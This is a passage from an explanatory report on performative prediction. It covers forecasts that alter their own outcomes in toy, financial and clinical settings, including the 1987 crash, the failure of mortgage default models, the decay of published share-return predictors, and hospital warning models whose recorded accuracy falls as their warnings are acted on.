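Another option is regularisation, a penalty in training that pulls a model's predictions towards zero. Developers normally use it to stop a model from fitting random noise, but *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that it can also control feedback. The paper studies outcomes that equal a fixed part, such as the quality of a video, plus a multiple of the model's own prediction. In the special case of the pool, the fixed part is 900 and the multiple is −k. With a penalty of strength δ, retraining settles if k < 1 + δ.

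For the pool, this penalty amounts to dividing last week's attendance by 1 + δ. With k = 1.1 and δ = 0.2, the forecasts settle at 391, but 470 people come every week. The error no longer grows, but it stays at 78. Hardt shows that multiplying the forecast by (1 + δ + k) / (1 + k) corrects this error, giving 429, the true balance point. The pool can make this correction only if it knows k.

### Two possible balance points

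The swimming pool has one balance point, and the forecasts stop converging to it when k passes 1. In other systems, the forecasts can stay stable and accurate until the balance point disappears.

Herbert Simon's argument that a published forecast can come true allows for more than one such forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the argument with a square that has the forecast on its horizontal side and the outcome on its vertical side. A continuous curve from the left edge of the square to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where the forecast and the outcome are equal, but it may cross the diagonal several times.

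A bank run is one example. Suppose a model publicly forecasts the share of a bank's customers who will withdraw their savings this week, and customers know nothing else about each other's plans. In a normal week, 5% withdraw for ordinary reasons. A forecast of 20% or less worries nobody. Each percentage point above 20% frightens another 3% of customers into withdrawing, up to 60% at a forecast of 40% or more.

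Forecasts of 5%, 27.5% and 65% are then all correct. If the bank uses last week's withdrawals as its forecast, the forecast moves to 5% if it starts below 27.5% and to 65% if it starts above. A forecast of exactly 27.5% stays there, but even the smallest error moves later forecasts away from it.

Suppose that a weakening economy slowly raises ordinary withdrawals from 5% to 20%. The forecasts have only small errors during this rise. But when ordinary withdrawals reach 21%, the lower balance point no longer exists. The bank forecasts total withdrawals of 21%, but the actual total is 24%. In the following weeks, the total rises to 33%, 60% and then 81%. If ordinary withdrawals then fall back to 19%, total withdrawals fall only to 79%, because the high forecast keeps the panic going.

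Measuring the feedback strength before the run would have given zero, because small changes to a forecast below 20% affected nobody. For forecasts between 20% and 40%, the feedback strength is 3. A measurement under ordinary conditions can therefore miss the part of the response that matters most.

### Reactions that begin once they pay

People can also react suddenly when reacting becomes worthwhile. Suppose the bank in the earlier loan example still requires a score of 600, but applicants can raise their scores only through a consultant, who charges $300 for 50 points. While a loan is worth $290 to each applicant, nobody pays. If the bank improves its terms and the loan becomes worth $310, everyone between 550 and 600 pays, and the score suddenly becomes much less informative. The change is this sudden only if applicants face similar costs. If the consultant's price varied from $100 to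 $500 between applicants, gaming would increase gradually as loans became more valuable.

A cutoff can also keep retraining from settling on a stable model. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) studies a population in which some people never change their features and the rest game the rule perfectly whenever the gain is worth the effort. The paper proves that no stable cutoff exists, however small either group is. At a low cutoff, many unqualified applicants raise their scores to exactly the cutoff, so the retrained model raises it to exclude them. At a higher cutoff, the people just below it are mostly honest applicants whom the bank should have accepted, so retraining lowers it again. In a simulation with 100,000 people, the cutoff swung widely even when almost everyone was gaming the rule.

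Real people usually react less neatly. Perfect gaming would leave a gap in the scores just below the cutoff, and Jagadeesan and colleagues report that several datasets show no such gap:

- American credit scores in 2003 had a smooth distribution, although lenders commonly required 620 for their best rates.
- Restaurant ratings on the review site Yelp showed no significant jump at the points where Yelp rounds them up to the next half star.
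- In a field experiment in Kenya, an app rewarded participants if it guessed that they had a high income. Even those who saw the exact rule often overshot or undershot it.

New York's school exit exams are an exception. Teachers who marked them used to push students just over the pass mark, which produced a visible jump in the scores there until marking reforms ended the practice. Unlike most loan applicants, the teachers knew the rule exactly and had full control over the score. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that if people aim at slightly wrong cutoffs, their response becomes smooth and a stable cutoff exists again, at least in the sense that small adjustments don't improve it.

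The jump may instead come from the decision maker. When schools use a cutoff to decide which students get extra help, the chance of graduating can change abruptly at that point, and Farina and Perdomo cite evidence of this from Wisconsin. They show how such a jump affects retraining with an outcome that responds like the one in the Covid-19 example. The outcome is 1 if the forecast is ½ or less and 0 if it is higher, so no forecast can be correct. A model that copies the last outcome alternates between 0 and 1 and is completely wrong every time. A model that averages all past outcomes moves towards ½, for instance through the forecasts ½, 1, ½, ⅔, ½ and ⅗, but the outcome still alternates, so each forecast misses by about a half.

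### Several forecasters at once

Many systems have more than one forecaster, and their influence adds up. Suppose three apps publish forecasts for the pool, each with a k of 0.4. If all three publish last week's attendance as their forecast, the total feedback strength is 1.2, and the errors grow by 20% a week. An operator who studied only its own app would wrongly conclude that it was far from the threshold.

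Adding up the influences works here because every app affects the others equally. For other cases, *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) arranges the influences in a table, or matrix. Each entry is an upper limit on how far one forecaster's best model moves when another forecaster's model moves by one unit. The paper proves that retraining settles if the matrix's spectral radius is below 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which the network multiplies a disturbance per round in the long run. For the three apps, it is 1.2. For four forecasters in a ring, each influencing only the next with strength 0.8, it is 0.8, so retraining settles. An earlier condition, which combined all the influences into one number, would give 1.6 for the ring and so could not confirm this.

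Accuracy can fall temporarily even when the spectral radius is below 1. Mahrous and Di Pietro simulated a network whose errors first grew and then died away. For spectral radii above 1, they constructed noisy systems in which every learning method accumulates losses in proportion to time, at least for a limited period. No general guarantee can therefore extend above 1, though a particular system there may not fail.

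Strong joint influence can also produce chaos, in which the models neither settle nor repeat a simple cycle. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study several learners who predict the same outcome, such as hedge funds that forecast a price and then move it by trading. Each learner i has an influence λᵢ, which could be a fund's capital, and L is the sum of these influences. In every round, the learners adjust their models in the direction that reduces their error, by an amount that depends on a learning rate η.

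Under some technical conditions, the models converge if L is fixed and the learning rates are small enough. But Piliouras and Yu prove that, in a setting with two features, any fixed learning rate, however small, leads to chaos once L exceeds some limit, which they call a carrying capacity. Their definition of chaos requires a very large set of starting points from which any two paths keep coming arbitrarily close together and then separating again. Someone who knew the starting point only approximately could not predict the models far ahead.

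In their simulated example, each model is described by the weight w that it gives to one of the two features, and the stable value is 0.7. If all learners start with the same w, the next value is

w / (w + (1 − w)e^(u(w − 0.7))), where u = 20η(1 + L)

With η = 0.05 and L = 14, u is 15. Starting from 0.2, the weights are 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47 and 0.96 (to two decimals), and they never settle at 0.7. The stable value stops attracting nearby models when u passes about 9.5, or an L of about 8.5 at this learning rate. Halving the learning rate raises that limit to about 18, so slower learning can delay the instability, but enough new learners will still cause it.

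The number of learners matters only because it affects their total influence. Piliouras and Yu note that a single learner with enough influence also becomes chaotic. Their slides include the examples of a navigation service that more drivers follow and a credit market that more banks enter, but these are suggested applications, not measurements. The proof assumes one particular learning rule, an outcome that responds linearly, and learners that share a learning rate and start from identical models. It shows that simple forecasters can produce chaos among themselves, but an erratic market could have many other causes.

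### When a stable model is hard to find

If retraining fails past the threshold, a developer could try to calculate the stable model another way. This is easy for the pool, where the answer is 900 / (1 + k) if k is known. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that it is much harder in general.

Anagnostides and colleagues show that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete when εβ/γ is only slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution always exists but may be very hard to find. The best-known complete problem in this class is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Researchers have found no efficient method for any PPAD-complete problem and generally doubt that one exists. The hardness result holds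 even when the loss is squared error and the data respond linearly to the model. They also prove that any method that learns about the system only by retraining may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

The difficulty comes from having many parameters together with limits on their values. Without the limits, if the response were linear and known, finding a stable model would only require solving a set of linear equations. The result is also about the worst case, so a particular credit or traffic model may be easy to stabilise even if its feedback is strong. Efficient methods can still find approximately stable models when the ratio exceeds 1 by a small enough margin, which depends on the precision the developer wants.

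Stronger regularisation can bring the ratio back below 1, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that it may remove the stable models worth finding. Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem with their looser requirement, which judges a sequence of models instead of a single one. A developer can meet it by choosing at random among the successive models that a suitable learning method produces. The resulting forecasts can still be inaccurate, as in the example where they settle at ½.

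### Estimating the threshold in a deployed system

A developer has to know the feedback strength to use any of these results. Hardt shows that in his model three successive versions are enough to calculate it. When k was 1.1, three consecutive forecasts from the pool were 440, 416 and 442.4. The second change divided by the first is 26.4 / (−24), or −1.1, which is exactly −k. The pool could then calculate the balance point and publish it without any more retraining.

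Outside events can easily distort this calculation, however. If rain had kept 30 people away in the last of these weeks, the third figure would have been 412.4 and the ratio 0.15, and the pool would have concluded that its forecast was slightly self-fulfilling. Training a model on many cases would reduce the effect of this kind of noise, but not the effect of an outside shift that changed all the cases together. Hardt notes that the ratio no longer isolates the feedback if the environment changes between versions.

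The problem is even harder with several forecasters. Mahrous and Di Pietro explain that each entry in their matrix describes how one forecaster would respond if another had used a different model, which ordinary records don't show. Two forecasters may also change at the same time because both are reacting to the same outside event. Mahrous and Di Pietro leave to future work whether an estimated spectral radius would predict instability in real systems.

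The theorems about a threshold also assume that people keep responding to forecasts in the same way while the models change. At the pool, visitors who had found it packed after a forecast of 108 would probably stop trusting the forecast. The share of followers might then drop below 80%, which would bring k back under 1 and let the forecasts become accurate again. If people resumed following the forecasts as accuracy improved, the pool could cross the threshold repeatedly.

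## Financial models undone by their own use

Some of the best-documented cases of models changing what they predict come from financial markets. Traders and lenders stake large sums on models, and the prices and defaults that follow are recorded. But many other things also move markets, so it is usually easier to show that a model failed than that its own use caused the failure.

### Option pricing and the 1987 crash

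An option gives its holder the right to trade an asset at a fixed price, called the strike price, on or before a certain date. A call option is a right to buy, and a put option is a right to sell. If a share trades at $35, a put with a strike price of $30 works like insurance, because its holder can still sell the share for $30 if it falls to $10.

In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost. Robert C. Merton, the son of the sociologist who described the self-fulfilling prophecy, gave it a firmer mathematical basis. The formula assumes that share prices move in small random steps, which makes a very large fall in one day extremely unlikely. Traders can observe all its inputs fairly directly except the share's volatility, which is how much its price fluctuates. They can also use the formula in reverse to calculate the volatility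 that would justify an option's market price, called the implied volatility. If the formula is right, all options on the same share with the same expiry date have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike prices.

Market prices didn't fit the formula at first. When the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in April 1973, one of the first traders to use the formula found that call options cost 30% to 40% more than it implied (MacKenzie and Bamford, *Counterperformativity*). *An Equation and Its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) describes how trading narrowed the gap. Black sold sheets of prices calculated from the formula, and traders used them to find pairs of options on the same share with different implied volatilities. They sold the more expensive option and bought the cheaper one, which pushed the two prices together. By the second half of the 1970s, the remaining differences were too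 small to matter economically.

The formula also helped make one of its assumptions more realistic. It assumes that traders can borrow the full cost of the shares they buy, which US rules prohibited. The rules later exempted professional option traders whose shareholdings were close to the amounts the formula gave.

Researchers disagree about how much the formula moved prices. *Constructing a market, performing theory*, a history of the Chicago exchange, argues that option theory succeeded because markets changed to fit its assumptions and traders used it, not because it described price patterns that already existed. Mixon (2009), in *Option Markets Implied Volatility*, agrees that prices moved much closer to the model, but finds that some basic patterns in implied volatility were the same before and after the formula. Mixon concludes that neither the formula nor the exchange fundamentally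 changed how people priced options. Their effects are also hard to separate because the two arrived almost together. The exchange made professionals compete to sell standard contracts, which could have lowered prices without any formula. MacKenzie and Bamford accept that nobody can be certain how much each contributed.

**Portfolio insurance.** In 1976 the economist Hayne Leland realised that investors could imitate a put option without buying one. The reasoning behind the formula shows that a constantly adjusted mix of shares and cash can reproduce an option's returns. To imitate a put, a fund sells shares as their price falls and buys them back as it rises. Suppose a fund wants to protect a million shares, each worth $100, against any fall over the next year. With a volatility of 20% and no interest, the formula implies that it should keep about 540,000 of them. If the price drops to $90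 the next day, it should keep only 335,000, and at $80, 155,000.

One fund can do this without moving the price much. If many funds do it together, their sales lower the price further, and the formula then requires them to sell again. Suppose an outside event lowers prices by 1%, and every 1% fall leads insured funds to sell enough to cause another fall of k%. If k is less than 1, the total fall is 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) percent, which is 2% when k is 0.5 and 10% when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, prices keep falling until other buyers step in or the funds run out of shares to sell.

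The value of k depends on how much money follows the strategy. Nobody knows what k was in 1987, but in stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a member of a task force that investigated the crash recalls that the strategy covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares.

In the crash of 19 October 1987, the S&P 500 index of American shares fell by about 20%, and S&P 500 futures, which are contracts to trade the index at a later date, fell by 29%. MacKenzie and Bamford cite a calculation that such a fall in the futures would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁶⁰ if the formula's assumptions were true.

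*A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) describes the role of portfolio insurance in the crash. Shares had fallen by more than 9% in the previous week, after bad trade figures and a proposal to tax takeovers more heavily. By Friday evening, portfolio insurers had sold less than their models called for. Other institutions expected the remaining sales and tried to sell first. On Monday, portfolio insurers made roughly 40% of futures sales, excluding those by market makers, the dealers who trade with everyone.

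Regulators and exchanges disagreed about how much this mattered. The Securities and Exchange Commission thought the insurers had concentrated and sped up the selling. It also thought they had discouraged buyers, who couldn't tell how many more sales were coming. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which ran the futures market, replied that portfolio insurance was only one of many sources of selling. The acting head of the futures regulator said the trading records didn't fit a downward spiral at all.

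The economist Peter Fortune (1993) reviews two studies that support the sceptics. In a spiral, falling futures prices would pull share prices down, and falling share prices would then pull futures down again. Using minute-by-minute data, Santoni found the first effect but not the second. Share trades were reported late that day, so errors in the data may partly explain this result. Roll found that all 22 national stock markets in his study fell in October 1987, which had happened in no other month since 1981. The American market fell less than those of other countries, and markets with index futures or options did no worse than markets without them.

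Roll's results make it unlikely that portfolio insurance started the fall, but it could still have made the American fall deeper. Fortune doubts the spiral, yet concludes that economic news can't explain the size of the crash. By his calculation, rising interest rates could account for a fall of about 6.4% in the last days of the week before the crash, when the market fell about 10%. Company insiders, who should have been the first to know if their firms were worth less, bought an unusually large number of their own firms' shares that month.

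The crash contradicted the formula's assumption about share prices, and the formula then stopped fitting option prices as well. In *Implied Binomial Trees*, Rubinstein (1994) compared pairs of S&P 500 call options, one with a strike price about 9% below the index and the other about 9% above. For each pair, he calculated the smallest error the formula must make on at least one of the options, whatever volatility a trader enters.

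| Year | Typical minimum error |
|---|---|
| 1986 | 0.7% |
| 1987 | 1.6% |
| 1988 | 7.0% |
| 1989 | 7.7% |
| 1990 | 11.2% |
| 1991 | 13.1% |
| 1992 | 15.3% |

In 1986, implied volatility was about 18.5% for the options with the lower strike price and about 17% for those with the higher one. By 1992, the figures were 19% and 12.5%. Rubinstein suggests that investors had developed "crash-o-phobia" and become willing to pay more for protection against another crash. MacKenzie and Bamford report that the earlier pattern has never returned.

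MacKenzie and Bamford call cases like this, in which using a model makes the world less like the model, "counterperformativity". They say the term fits only to the extent that portfolio insurance made the crash worse. It probably did, given the insurers' share of futures sales, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. There is better evidence, from the timing, that the crash changed how investors priced options.

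The Options Clearing Corporation, which guarantees exchange-traded options in the US, later chose a risk model partly to avoid this kind of feedback. It requires traders' firms to deposit money against possible losses, and a sudden demand for larger deposits can force people to sell in a crisis. On the evening of the crash, buyers of S&P futures owed twenty times the amount that normally changed hands in a day, according to MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). If a model treats extreme price changes as almost impossible, its estimate of risk rises sharply after one occurs, and the required deposits increase greatly at the worst time. The corporation switched to a model in which extreme changes are fairly common, so a crash would change the risk estimates and the deposits much less.

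### Mortgage models before the 2008 crisis

Mortgage default models estimate the chance that a borrower will stop repaying. They became more important in the US as lenders increasingly sold their mortgages to investors in large bundles, a practice called securitisation. The investors never met the borrowers, so they relied on what *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) calls hard information, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. A loan officer can also gather soft information, for example that the borrower may soon lose their job or that the house is overvalued.

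Soft information takes time to collect, and investors can't check it, so they won't pay extra for it. A lender that sells its loans therefore has much less reason to collect it than one that keeps them. Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score. Eighty of them have a 5% chance of default, and the other 20 have a 50% chance. If a loan officer identifies and rejects the risky 20, the default rate is 5%. If nobody checks and all 100 get loans, it is 14%. A model trained on the screened loans will still predict 5% for the unscreened ones, because the credit scores are the same.

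Rajan and colleagues tested this idea on subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit records. Lenders securitised about 35% of these loans between 1997 and 2000, and an average of about 70% from 2001. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in interest rates on new loans in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, which suggests that lenders had come to ignore most other information.

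They then fitted a default model, similar to those rating agencies used, to loans from 1997 to 2000. When they applied it to later loans, it predicted too few defaults in every year, and the error grew. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted within two years, but the model had predicted about 6%. The gap reached 14.7 percentage points for loans made in 2005 and 25.5 points for those made in 2006. Refitting the model on all loans up to the previous year reduced these gaps to 8.3 and 15.1 points but did not close them, because lending standards were falling faster than the data reflected.

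Several other results support the explanation. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and large loans relative to the value of their houses, for whom soft information should matter most. They were smaller for loans with full paperwork on the borrower's job and income, because some of the missing information was on file. As a check, Rajan and colleagues also fitted a model to part of the 1997–2000 period and tested it on loans from 1999 and 2000, when securitisation was still low, and its average error was about zero.

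The main alternative explanation is the fall in house prices, which would have raised defaults even if lenders had kept checking borrowers. Falling prices can't explain the errors on loans made from 2001 to 2004, while prices were rising. For the later loans, Rajan and colleagues gave the model the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan, which a real forecaster couldn't have known. About half of the error remained, so house prices seem to have been a large part of the cause for the later loans, but not all of it.

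The study is good evidence that the link between credit scores and defaults changed with securitisation, but weaker evidence that default models caused the change. The models made it easier for investors to buy loans on hard information alone, but the study measures the growth of securitisation, not the effect of the models. In that respect it is closer to the Lucas critique, which is what Rajan and colleagues call it, than to the swimming pool example.

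**Gaming the ratings.** The evidence that people exploited the rating agencies' models is more direct. The agencies grade how safe an investment is, and many investors could buy only securities with high grades. MacKenzie and Bamford explain that the agencies let banks download their rating models as software. A bank could then try different bundles of loans until it found the one that paid the most interest and still got the grade it wanted. Since riskier borrowers pay higher interest, this was almost the same as searching for the riskiest bundle that would pass. Two people told MacKenzie that they had helped build systems that automated the search.

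This is strategic classification, with banks in place of loan applicants. MacKenzie and Bamford report that securities made from subprime mortgages defaulted at about a hundred times the rates that the rating agency Standard & Poor's had assumed in 2006. They argue that the assumptions were reasonable given past experience, but became wrong because banks exploited the model. The interviews are strong evidence that banks did this, but they don't show how much of the error came from gaming rather than from falling house prices or careless lending.

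The rating agency Moody's shows why a company may not notice that its model is failing. Its model, introduced in 2000, treated credit scores as the main predictor of default. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Predictive Models Can Lose the Plot* reports that as more lenders used the scores, borrowers found ways to raise them artificially. The average score of subprime borrowers rose from 611 in 1997 to 636 in 2006, but Rajan and colleagues link this rise to a rule of thumb that led lenders to expand mainly among borrowers with scores above 620, so it doesn't show how much scores were inflated. By 2008 Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA, its top grade.

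MIT Sloan Management Review calls the problem "algorithmic inertia", in which an organisation uses a model to track a changing environment but fails to keep up with the changes. The account relies largely on testimony that Moody's executives gave under oath to a government inquiry. A senior manager said that a committee responsible for issues like falling lending standards had never discussed them. When Moody's adapted its model to subprime loans in 2006, it extended the loss estimates for safer loans instead of making new ones. It tested the ratings against 1,250 economic scenarios, but analysts didn't update these as conditions changed.

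The people who built the model also worked apart from the committees that used it. When a rating looked wrong, the committee adjusted it with improvised rules and didn't ask why the model had produced it. The developers could have learned from the committees' doubts that something had changed, but the adjustments hid the problem. Such mistakes are easy to find after a disaster, and a single company can't show how often they lead to one. But they help explain how errors that grew over several years could go uncorrected.

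### Published predictors of share returns

Financial economists have published many patterns that seem to predict which shares will do well. These patterns often weaken after publication, and there are two common explanations. Investors may read the study and trade on the pattern, which raises the price of the shares it favours and lowers their future returns. Alternatively, the pattern may never have been as strong as it looked. If researchers test hundreds of patterns, some will fit past data by luck, a problem called data mining.

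McLean and Pontiff, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, separate the two explanations by using the delay between research and publication. They collected 97 published predictors and measured the returns from trading on each one in three periods:

- the years that the original study covered
- the time between the end of those data and the study's publication
- the time after publication

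In the second period, after the original data ends but before publication, chance patterns in that data no longer inflate the predictor's returns, and most investors haven't heard of it yet. Average returns were 26% lower in that period than in the first, and 58% lower after publication. A strategy that earned 10% a year in the original data would therefore earn 7.4% before publication and 4.2% afterwards. McLean and Pontiff attribute the difference between the two declines, 32% of the original return, to investors who learned of the predictor from the publication. They treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of data mining because some investors may, for example, have seen an early draft and begun trading before the study appeared.

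The CFA Institute (2016), a professional body for investment analysts, notes that nobody had previously compared all three periods for so many predictors. The estimated effect changed as the work developed, and the magazine Fortune (2012) reported that an earlier version with 82 predictors found a decay of about 35% after publication.

Two other findings suggest that trading caused much of the later decline. Predictors that had offered higher returns lost more after publication, as one would expect if those returns attracted more investors. Returns also stayed higher for shares that are risky or expensive to trade, where investors find it harder to exploit a pattern. McLean and Pontiff also found that once a predictor is published, its returns move more closely with those of other published predictors, probably because the same investors trade on all of them.

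This is probably the strongest evidence among the financial cases, because it covers many predictors and the delay before publication gives a rough comparison period without most of the feedback. But it isn't a randomised experiment. Trading became cheaper over the decades, which could have weakened old patterns even without publication, though that alone wouldn't explain why returns fell further after each study appeared.

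Trading signals from language models could decay in a similar way. An investment fund might have a model read news headlines and buy a company's shares when the model classifies a headline about it as good news. If many funds used similar models, they would place similar orders, and the price would adjust before most of them could profit.

A simpler explanation for a decline in such a signal could be that the model's training text described how markets reacted to the headlines used to test it. For example, a language model trained on text from 2025 may have learned how markets reacted to the headlines of 2024. Testing it on those headlines would exaggerate its skill, and its returns would fall on newer headlines even if nobody else used it. To show that adoption caused the decline, a researcher would need to use only headlines from after the model's training and check whether returns kept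 falling as more funds adopted such models. If trading was the cause, returns should also fall most steeply for shares that are cheap to trade, as they did for the published predictors.

### Zillow's house-buying business

In 2018 the property website Zillow started Zillow Offers, a business that used the company's price estimates, called Zestimates, to buy houses, renovate them and resell them at a profit. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, this worked fairly well for the first few years. But in the last quarter of 2021, Zillow lost an average of $25,000 on each house it sold and wrote down $881 million.

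MIT Sloan Management Review attributes the failure to an outside shift that the model didn't adjust to, when the housing market became more volatile in 2021. This is plausible because Zillow had to predict the price at which it could resell a house months after buying it. If price growth slows during those months, an offer that was reasonable when Zillow made it becomes too high.

Zillow's own buying could also have contributed. If the company bought many houses in one neighbourhood, it would have raised local prices. Its model could then have learned from those prices and produced higher offers, until Zillow had to sell the houses and pushed prices down again.

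The model can also fail without Zillow affecting prices. Suppose it values two houses at $300,000 each. One is worth $320,000, and the other is worth $280,000 because it has a problem only its owner knows about. If Zillow offers $300,000 for both, only the second owner will accept. The estimates are right on average, but Zillow overpays by $20,000 for the one house it buys. Economists call this adverse selection, and it makes a model less accurate on the cases its user acts on than on cases in general.

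Adverse selection can't explain the losses by itself, since it would have reduced profits from the start. But it would have become more costly when a volatile market made the estimates less accurate. The total losses don't show whether Zillow's purchases affected local prices. One test would be to compare the model's errors in cities where Zillow bought many houses with its errors in similar cities where it bought few. If the errors were equally large in both, Zillow's effect on local prices was probably not the main cause. Comparing houses that Zillow bought with similar ones whose owners rejected its offers would show how much selection mattered. Without such comparisons, the change in the market is the simplest explanation, and Zillow Offers is weak evidence that a model can cause its own failure.

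### Why only some of the failures were sudden

The 1987 crash took a day, while the mortgage models and the published predictors lost accuracy over years. Zillow's losses grew within months, but their cause is too uncertain for the case to show how quickly self-caused failures develop.

The two cases differ mainly in whether acting on a model gives people more reason to act on it again. An insured fund that sold shares in 1987 helped to lower their price, so it and every similar fund had to sell more. Investors who trade on a published predictor reduce the profit that attracted them, so fewer investors join in and the predictor weakens gradually. Portfolio insurers also had to act quickly, while investors can take years to learn about a predictor and decide whether it is worth the trading costs.

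The mortgage models failed gradually as lenders changed their habits over several years, and the errors grew with each year's loans. A bad loan can take two years to default, and many securities kept their high ratings in the meantime, so investors discovered the failure suddenly. Rajan and colleagues note that an index based on AAA-rated subprime securities then fell by about 45% in eight months from July 2007. The error in the option-pricing formula grew both suddenly and gradually. It jumped between 1987 and 1988 and then kept growing for at least four more years, long after the insurers had stopped selling.

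## Clinical models whose success looks like failure

The financial models lost accuracy when people exploited them or when too many people followed them at once. A hospital's model can appear to lose accuracy because staff act on its warnings and keep patients from deteriorating. The warnings then look like errors, as the shop's rice forecast did. In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue that the more effective a model and the treatment it prompts are, the faster the model will seem to degrade.

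When a model only appears to fail in this way, its predictions are still as good as they were. But a hospital that mistakes this for a real failure may retrain the model on the misleading records, and the retrained model may then estimate new patients' risks incorrectly. The records also stay in the hospital's database, where they can damage future models trained on them, including models that predict something else.

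### Prevented events in the records

Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients would deteriorate under its usual care. A model flags 150 patients, including 80 of those 100. Staff treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents half of the 80 deteriorations. As a result, 40 flagged patients and 20 unflagged patients deteriorate.

| Measure | If staff ignored the model | In the hospital's records |
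|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 80 of 150, or 53% | 40 of 150, or 27% |
| Sensitivity | 80 of 100, or 80% | 40 of 60, or 67% |
| Specificity | 830 of 900, or 92% | 830 of 940, or 88% |
| Negative predictive value (share of unflagged patients who stay well) | 830 of 850, or 98% | 830 of 850, or 98% |

The model still ranks patients by their original risk as well as before, but even its AUROC falls. With only two scores, flagged and unflagged, the AUROC drops from 0.86 to 0.77 because the staff changed the outcomes of the patients the model ranked highest. If the treatment always worked, the only patients to deteriorate would be 20 whom the model had not flagged, and the AUROC would be 0.42, below the 0.5 expected from random ranking.

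Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) show the same effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, using a published model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients. They edited the model's patient records to imitate extra treatment prompted by its warnings. As this treatment became more common and more effective, the measured AUROC fell from 0.86 to as low as 0.24, although the model did not change.

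A much worse model could produce exactly the same records. Suppose only 60 of 1,000 patients at a second hospital would deteriorate. Its model flags 150 patients, including 40 of the 60, and the treatment there is useless. Its records also show a positive predictive value of 27% and a sensitivity of 67%, but here those are the model's true values.

In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) discuss how a hospital might misread such figures. One of their examples is a model that warns when a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Staff respond with fluids and a steroid. If the treatment prevents the low blood pressure, the model seems to overestimate risk, and staff may stop trusting it.

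Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how often staff follow a model's warnings, since poor measured accuracy could be a sign of success if staff follow most of them. This measurement is useful, but it can't show on its own whether the poor accuracy reflects success, because staff at both of the invented hospitals could follow every warning even though the treatment works at only one.

### Correcting the measured accuracy

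Ansari and colleagues' correction uses an estimate of what would have happened without the model. Its main quantity is the model's causal effect, CE, which is the change the model brings about in the share of all patients who have the outcome. At the first hospital this share falls from 10% to 6%, so CE is −0.04. The corrected positive predictive value is

recorded value − CE / (share of patients flagged) = 0.267 + 0.04 / 0.15 = 0.533

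This adds the 40 prevented events back to the 150 flagged patients and restores the original 53%. For sensitivity, the correction is

1 − (share of all patients who are unflagged and deteriorate) / (recorded event rate − CE) = 1 − 0.02 / (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.80

A similar formula restores the specificity to 92%, and the negative predictive value needs no correction. At the second hospital, CE is zero, so the positive predictive value stays at 27%.

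In practice, nobody can observe how many patients would have deteriorated without the model. A hospital could use the rate from before it introduced the model, but this works only if nothing else has changed. A bad flu season or a new drug would also alter the rate. Ansari and colleagues therefore calculate CE from the treatment:

CE = E(after) × T(after) − E(before) × T(before)

T is the share of patients who get the treatment, and E is its average effect on their risk. "Before" and "after" refer to the introduction of the model. Suppose staff at the first hospital already treated 50 patients on their own judgement, which lowered those patients' risk by 20 percentage points on average. With the model, they treat those 50 patients plus the 150 the model flagged, and the average reduction across all 200 is 25 points. CE is then −0.25 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.05, which is again −0.04.

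Estimating E is the hard part because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients can make a good treatment look useless. Researchers can adjust for how ill the patients were, but only using what was recorded, and no test can prove that everything important was recorded. If the hospital underestimated the benefit of treatment by 5 points in both periods, the corrected positive predictive value would be 48% instead of 53%.

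The size of this error depends on how many extra treatments the model leads to per warning. In the example there is one extra treatment per warning, so an error of 5 points in E causes an error of 5 points in the result. If the treatment is a bed in a full intensive care unit, the model can change who gets a bed but not how many people do, and the errors before and after nearly cancel. This assumes that E is off by the same amount in both periods, which could easily be false if the model changes which patients get treatment.

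The correction also assumes that the model affects patients only through its warnings and the treatment that follows. This assumption fails if staff can see and act on the underlying scores, or if they watch unflagged patients less closely. The method covers only yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient or hospital stay.

Ansari and colleagues tested the correction on a million simulated patients. When the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the recorded positive predictive value was about 65% too low in relative terms, while the corrected value stayed close to the true value. But the simulated doctors never based treatment decisions on information missing from the patient's records, so the test shows only that the algebra works when records are complete, which is rare in real hospitals.

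Another way to deal with treatment is to model it together with the outcome, as Lenert and colleagues propose. Ansari and colleagues warn against simply adding treatment as another input, because treated patients are usually sicker and an ordinary model may learn to associate treatment with higher risk. Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that estimate a patient's risk under a stated treatment plan, much like the paired forecasts in the Covid-19 example. Such models ideally need data from randomised trials. Without that data, they depend on the same untestable assumption about the records.

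A hospital can at least get a reliable baseline figure by running the model with its predictions hidden from staff, as *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes. Once staff rely on the model, the hospital could keep that figure up to date by withholding warnings about some patients, but Ansari and colleagues point out that this could put those patients at risk.

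### Retraining on treated patients

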